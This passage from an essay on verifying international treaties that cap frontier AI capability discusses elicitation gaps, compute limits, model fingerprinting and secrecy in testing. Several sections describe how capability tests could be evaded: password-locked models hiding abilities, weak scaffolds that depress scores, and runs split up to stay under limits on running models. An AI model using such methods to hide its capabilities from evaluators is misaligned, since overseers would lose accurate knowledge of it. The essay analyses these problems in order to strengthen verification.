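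Harack and colleagues also suggest that an agreement could require states to submit their algorithms to any tests developed later. A state that had hidden something would know that it might eventually have to fail a test or refuse a reasonable one, and other states might treat a refusal as a violation. The same requirement could apply to stored weights, which would make password locks and other ways of hiding capabilities riskier.

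A retest can come too late, though. If a model passes in January and someone finds a much better scaffold in October, the rival's companies and army may already depend on the model. The rival would not have cheated, and it would have strong reasons to dispute the new result.

The treaty could specify in advance what happens in such cases, perhaps allowing a few months to replace the model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists increasingly severe responses to an ambiguous finding: a request for clarification, a focused investigation, closer inspection, a temporary shutdown of computers and partial penalties. Retests would also show how much the first tests had missed, so the parties could base the next margin on evidence.

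The tests would have to be frequent by the standards of arms control. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) calls the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991 perhaps the closest precedent for a limit on frontier AI. That treaty was to last 15 years, and a party had to give six months' notice before leaving. If horizons doubled every 4.7 months, they would double 38 times in 15 years and grow 2.4-fold during the notice period. A number set at signing would soon be of little use unless the treaty also created a body that could revise the test.

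### A limit for a named opponent

The treaty could instead name the actor and its resources. A clause might require that 50 engineers with 2,000 chips be unable to raise a model's horizon above 8 hours within six months, and a test team of that size would try to do it. Unlike in the fixed test, the team could use any method, including retraining the model and choosing its own scaffold.

Agreeing on the resources would be the hard part. The inspected state would want a small team with a short deadline, and the inspector would want a large one. If the rival had 500 engineers and private data on software flaws, a test with fewer resources would underestimate what it could do. The test would also be slow. At AISI's February rate, the frontier would advance by a factor of 2.4 during the six months.

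But the parties wouldn't need an exact description of the rival. They could choose a strong test team and adjust its computing budget to the number of chips each state declares, which inspectors can check more easily than the state's engineering talent. The team could also start work while the developer is still training the model. Goemans and colleagues doubt that even this standard would let testers foresee everything later users might achieve, so the parties would still need a margin and later retests.

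### Limits on training

Most existing proposals instead limit the computation used to train a model. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and require approval and monitoring above 10<sup>22</sup>. The ban would cover new models trained on the scale of DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, or the larger of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which took about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>. The MIRI researchers who drafted the treaty set the limit low because they accept that nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous.

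Limits on training would help because testers can't try every kind of further training. The draft treaty would stop a rival from retraining a model on the scale that Cursor retrained Kimi K2.5, but it would do less about models that already exist. In the example, the 14-hour model has finished training, and such a treaty could let its owner keep running it with any number of tokens.

As methods improve, developers can also get more ability from the same computation. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an international agency that could lower the limit to compensate. But a lower limit is harder to enforce, because a smaller hidden data center is enough to break it. *How to Catch a GPU* argues that the search for hidden computers would be the first part of enforcement to fail.

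Satellites can reliably find data centers that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. MIRI's draft would require monitoring any group of more than 16 such chips, a threshold about 600 times lower. Inspectors would also have sales records and informants, but these are also incomplete. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Some of the rest belong to smaller known companies, but hundreds of thousands or even millions have no known owner.

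Supporters can reply that new chips are much easier to track than old ones, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced chips and only three firms make the special memory they need. If inspectors followed every new chip from the factory, the hidden stock would stop growing and gradually become outdated. The draft would also restrict research into more efficient training. MIRI's researchers think their plan would be technically sufficient today, but say advances in AI could weaken it.

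### Limits on running models

In the example, a twentyfold increase in tokens turns a permitted model into a forbidden one, so the parties might limit the computation a model uses while it works. If no model could use more than 2.5 million tokens on a task, the 2-hour result would be a fair measure of what the model could do in that scaffold. *Keep the Future Human* would have its agency oversee the running of models as well as their training.

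The limit would be very hard to check because each forbidden run is small and costs only about $10. A data center that handled a trillion tokens a day could complete 20,000 runs of 50 million tokens daily. The operator could also stay under the limit by splitting a long task into several short runs and having the model save its notes at the end of each.

Goemans and colleagues consider having cloud companies watch for unusual amounts of computation, but they aren't sure that misuse would stand out from ordinary work. Privacy laws and encrypted workloads would make the monitoring harder. Cloud companies also couldn't monitor a state that ran the model on its own military computers.

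A limit on total use is more realistic. The methods that Baker and colleagues examine are meant for activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Some of these methods might also detect smaller uses, but power meters and whistleblowers probably wouldn't, because small uses need little electricity and few people. A treaty could therefore limit how many copies of a model a state runs at once, and so how many attacks it could carry out at once, but it couldn't reliably prevent a single 14-hour attack.

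### Warnings in place of a cap

Baker and colleagues doubt that anyone can hold AI below a fixed level of ability forever, since chips keep improving and training keeps getting cheaper. They suggest that checks on the most advanced models could mainly help states understand new abilities and prepare defenses before those abilities spread. A treaty with this aim might require a state to notify the others when a model's horizon reaches 2, 4 and 8 hours, and to share details of the tests.

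Testing mistakes would do less harm under such a treaty. If a test measured a 2-hour time horizon for a model whose real horizon was 14 hours, the other states would be warned late, but nobody would have relied on such models not existing for their security. The developer would also have less reason to hide a high score, because reporting one wouldn't force it to give up the model.

The warning time could still be short. If open-weight models remain four to five months behind on hacking tasks, defenders would have about that long before anyone could download a similar ability. A state that wanted to surprise its rivals might also keep silent, and a state that received a warning might respond by speeding up its own program.

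Notification would help most if the treaty also required developers to wait before using a model widely. Software companies could use the delay to fix flaws that the new model finds. Baker and colleagues also mention slowing chip production to gain more time, though they consider this costly. People who think a sufficiently capable model could itself cause a catastrophe would find these measures inadequate, since a warning doesn't prevent anyone from building such a model. MIRI wrote its draft in response to that fear.

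These designs work better together than separately. A sensible capability limit would combine a test at several token budgets, a margin for gains that the test is likely to miss, and regular retests. A cap on training computation would make large surprises between tests less likely.

### Proving which model is under test

A capability test can't show that a rival is keeping to a limit if the rival submits a weaker model than the one it uses. MIRI's March 2026 *Summary* of a 2024 report by Scher and Thiergart proposes running the tests in secure hardware with code that both sides have approved. The rival would have to prove that the weights and code in the test match those it trained or deployed.

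To allow a check, the rival could register the fingerprint of the model it uses, and the neutral data center could calculate the fingerprint of the file that arrives for testing. If the two match, the files are the same. Inspectors also need to know that the rival's own data centers are running the registered model. Harack and colleagues describe a possible system that sends random questions to the chips in those data centers, which they could answer in time only with the right weights in memory. Loading a large model takes at least several seconds, so a chip running a different model could not load the registered one and reply in time.

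The hardware for confidential testing isn't ready to withstand a determined state. AISI has tried such testing with Anthropic and OpenMined, using chips that let several parties put encrypted data into an approved program without seeing each other's data. Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break current versions of these chips.

Even perfect hardware would not close the elicitation gap. In the example, the fingerprints could match and the approved program could correctly report a 2-hour horizon, yet the rival could still get 14 hours from the same weights by using more tokens. MIRI accepts that the science of testing would remain a problem even if the security worked, but hopes that testers might catch up if an agreement slowed AI progress.

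Baker and colleagues therefore treat checking compliance with a rule separately from deciding whether the rule achieves its purpose. Inspectors could verify beyond reasonable doubt that a model scored under 69 minutes. It would take separate evidence to show that no model with such a score can carry out an 8-hour attack. Baker and colleagues leave that problem open and recommend cautious limits that experts review regularly.

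Harack and colleagues think the rule could also fail because even skilled inspectors with full access might miss a password-locked model unless they had time to experiment with the rival's training method. Inspectors could use the method to train several small models on data they trust and see how ability grows with size. If the submitted model did much worse than expected from this trend, it might have hidden abilities. But the rival might never agree to this, because its training code may be its most valuable secret. Harack and colleagues suggest instead capping the size of models somewhat below the smallest one that could be dangerous, which is again a safety margin.

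### Secrets on both sides

The inspected state knows its model best but has good reason not to help the inspectors. Its engineers have spent months learning which prompts work and which mistakes a good scaffold can prevent. If they give the inspectors a mediocre scaffold, the model scores lower and the state can keep using it.

The inspector also has secrets to protect. Suppose an American agency knows of 30 unpublished software flaws and has a very good scaffold for turning such flaws into attacks. Using them in the test would give a better estimate of what a rival with similar assets could do. But if any details leaked, the rival could repair its own systems and copy the scaffold. The agency would probably withhold its best material, so the test would again give too low a score.

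Secrecy on both sides therefore makes the model look less capable. An inspector may sometimes want to exaggerate a capability, as the Air Force seems to have done with the Backfire's range. But in a joint test, the inspector would have to support its claim with a real success, which it could get only by using methods it might prefer to hide.

Harack and colleagues recommend that the parties design the testing system in the open but keep the test questions private. The rival would worry that those questions could expose weaknesses in its models, for instance by testing whether a military model recognizes a certain camouflage pattern. Harack and colleagues suggest that neutral experts could examine the questions, or each side could use its own software to check them for spying.

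Baker and colleagues describe a stricter protection, in which the secure computer reveals only whether the model passed or failed. Little information can then be stolen, but elicitation also gets worse, because testers need to see where the model got stuck to improve a scaffold. Lee and colleagues' scaffold-writing agent did much worse without full records of earlier attempts. An automated tester inside the secure computer might solve this by reading the records without releasing them, if both states trusted it.

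The treaty could also give the inspected state a reason to be honest by requiring each developer to declare the highest score it had measured for a model and the set-up that achieved it. If a defector or a leaked document later revealed a higher score, the false declaration would itself be a violation. Inspectors would have to prove only that the developer had known more than it admitted, not what the model could do in principle. Whistleblower programs could help uncover false declarations, though Baker and colleagues caution that their value depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. The treaty would also have to require a minimum amount of internal testing, because a developer could otherwise avoid learning an inconvenient score by never running the test.

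### Making a case with stolen weights

A state that has stolen a rival's weights can test them without anyone's permission, but it would struggle to convince other countries of what it found. Baker and colleagues note that third parties have difficulty verifying the findings of national intelligence agencies. A published score or a recording of an agent breaking into a test network could come from any model.

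The accuser would first have to prove where the weights came from. If the rival offers the model to the public, the accuser could show that the stolen copy and the public service respond almost identically to a long list of new prompts. That would be strong evidence, although small differences in hardware and settings can change the responses. This test can't be used on a secret military model, because there is no public version to compare with the stolen copy.

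A treaty registry would make this much easier. The accuser could give the file to a neutral laboratory, which would calculate its fingerprint and compare it with the one the rival had registered. A match would show that the file was the registered model and that the accuser hadn't fine-tuned it to raise the score. The laboratory could then watch it complete a fair sample of 10-hour tasks. But if the rival had never registered the model, which is likely if it was cheating, the laboratory would have no fingerprint to compare with the file's.

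To provide this proof, the accuser would have to admit the theft, and the rival would probably then find and close the security hole. The laboratory, a foreign institution, would need the weights and a scaffold good enough to show the result, giving it access to a dangerous model and some of the accuser's best methods. Publishing everything would convince more people, but it would also give criminals the model.

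An accuser who gets a rival's model to exceed the limit has shown only that the model can do so in the accuser's set-up. The rival could say that it had never used such a set-up and had believed its model complied. The treaty's drafters would need to specify whether that is a defense. The demonstration is enough if the treaty limits what anyone can do with the model. If the treaty limits only what the owner can do with it, the accuser also needs evidence about the owner's engineers, chips and private tools, which the weights don't provide.

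A stolen copy is even less useful for showing that a rival has complied. If the state tests the model for a year and never gets past 5 hours, it may privately decide that the treaty is working. But it can't prove this to a nervous ally, because another tester might have reached 9 hours.
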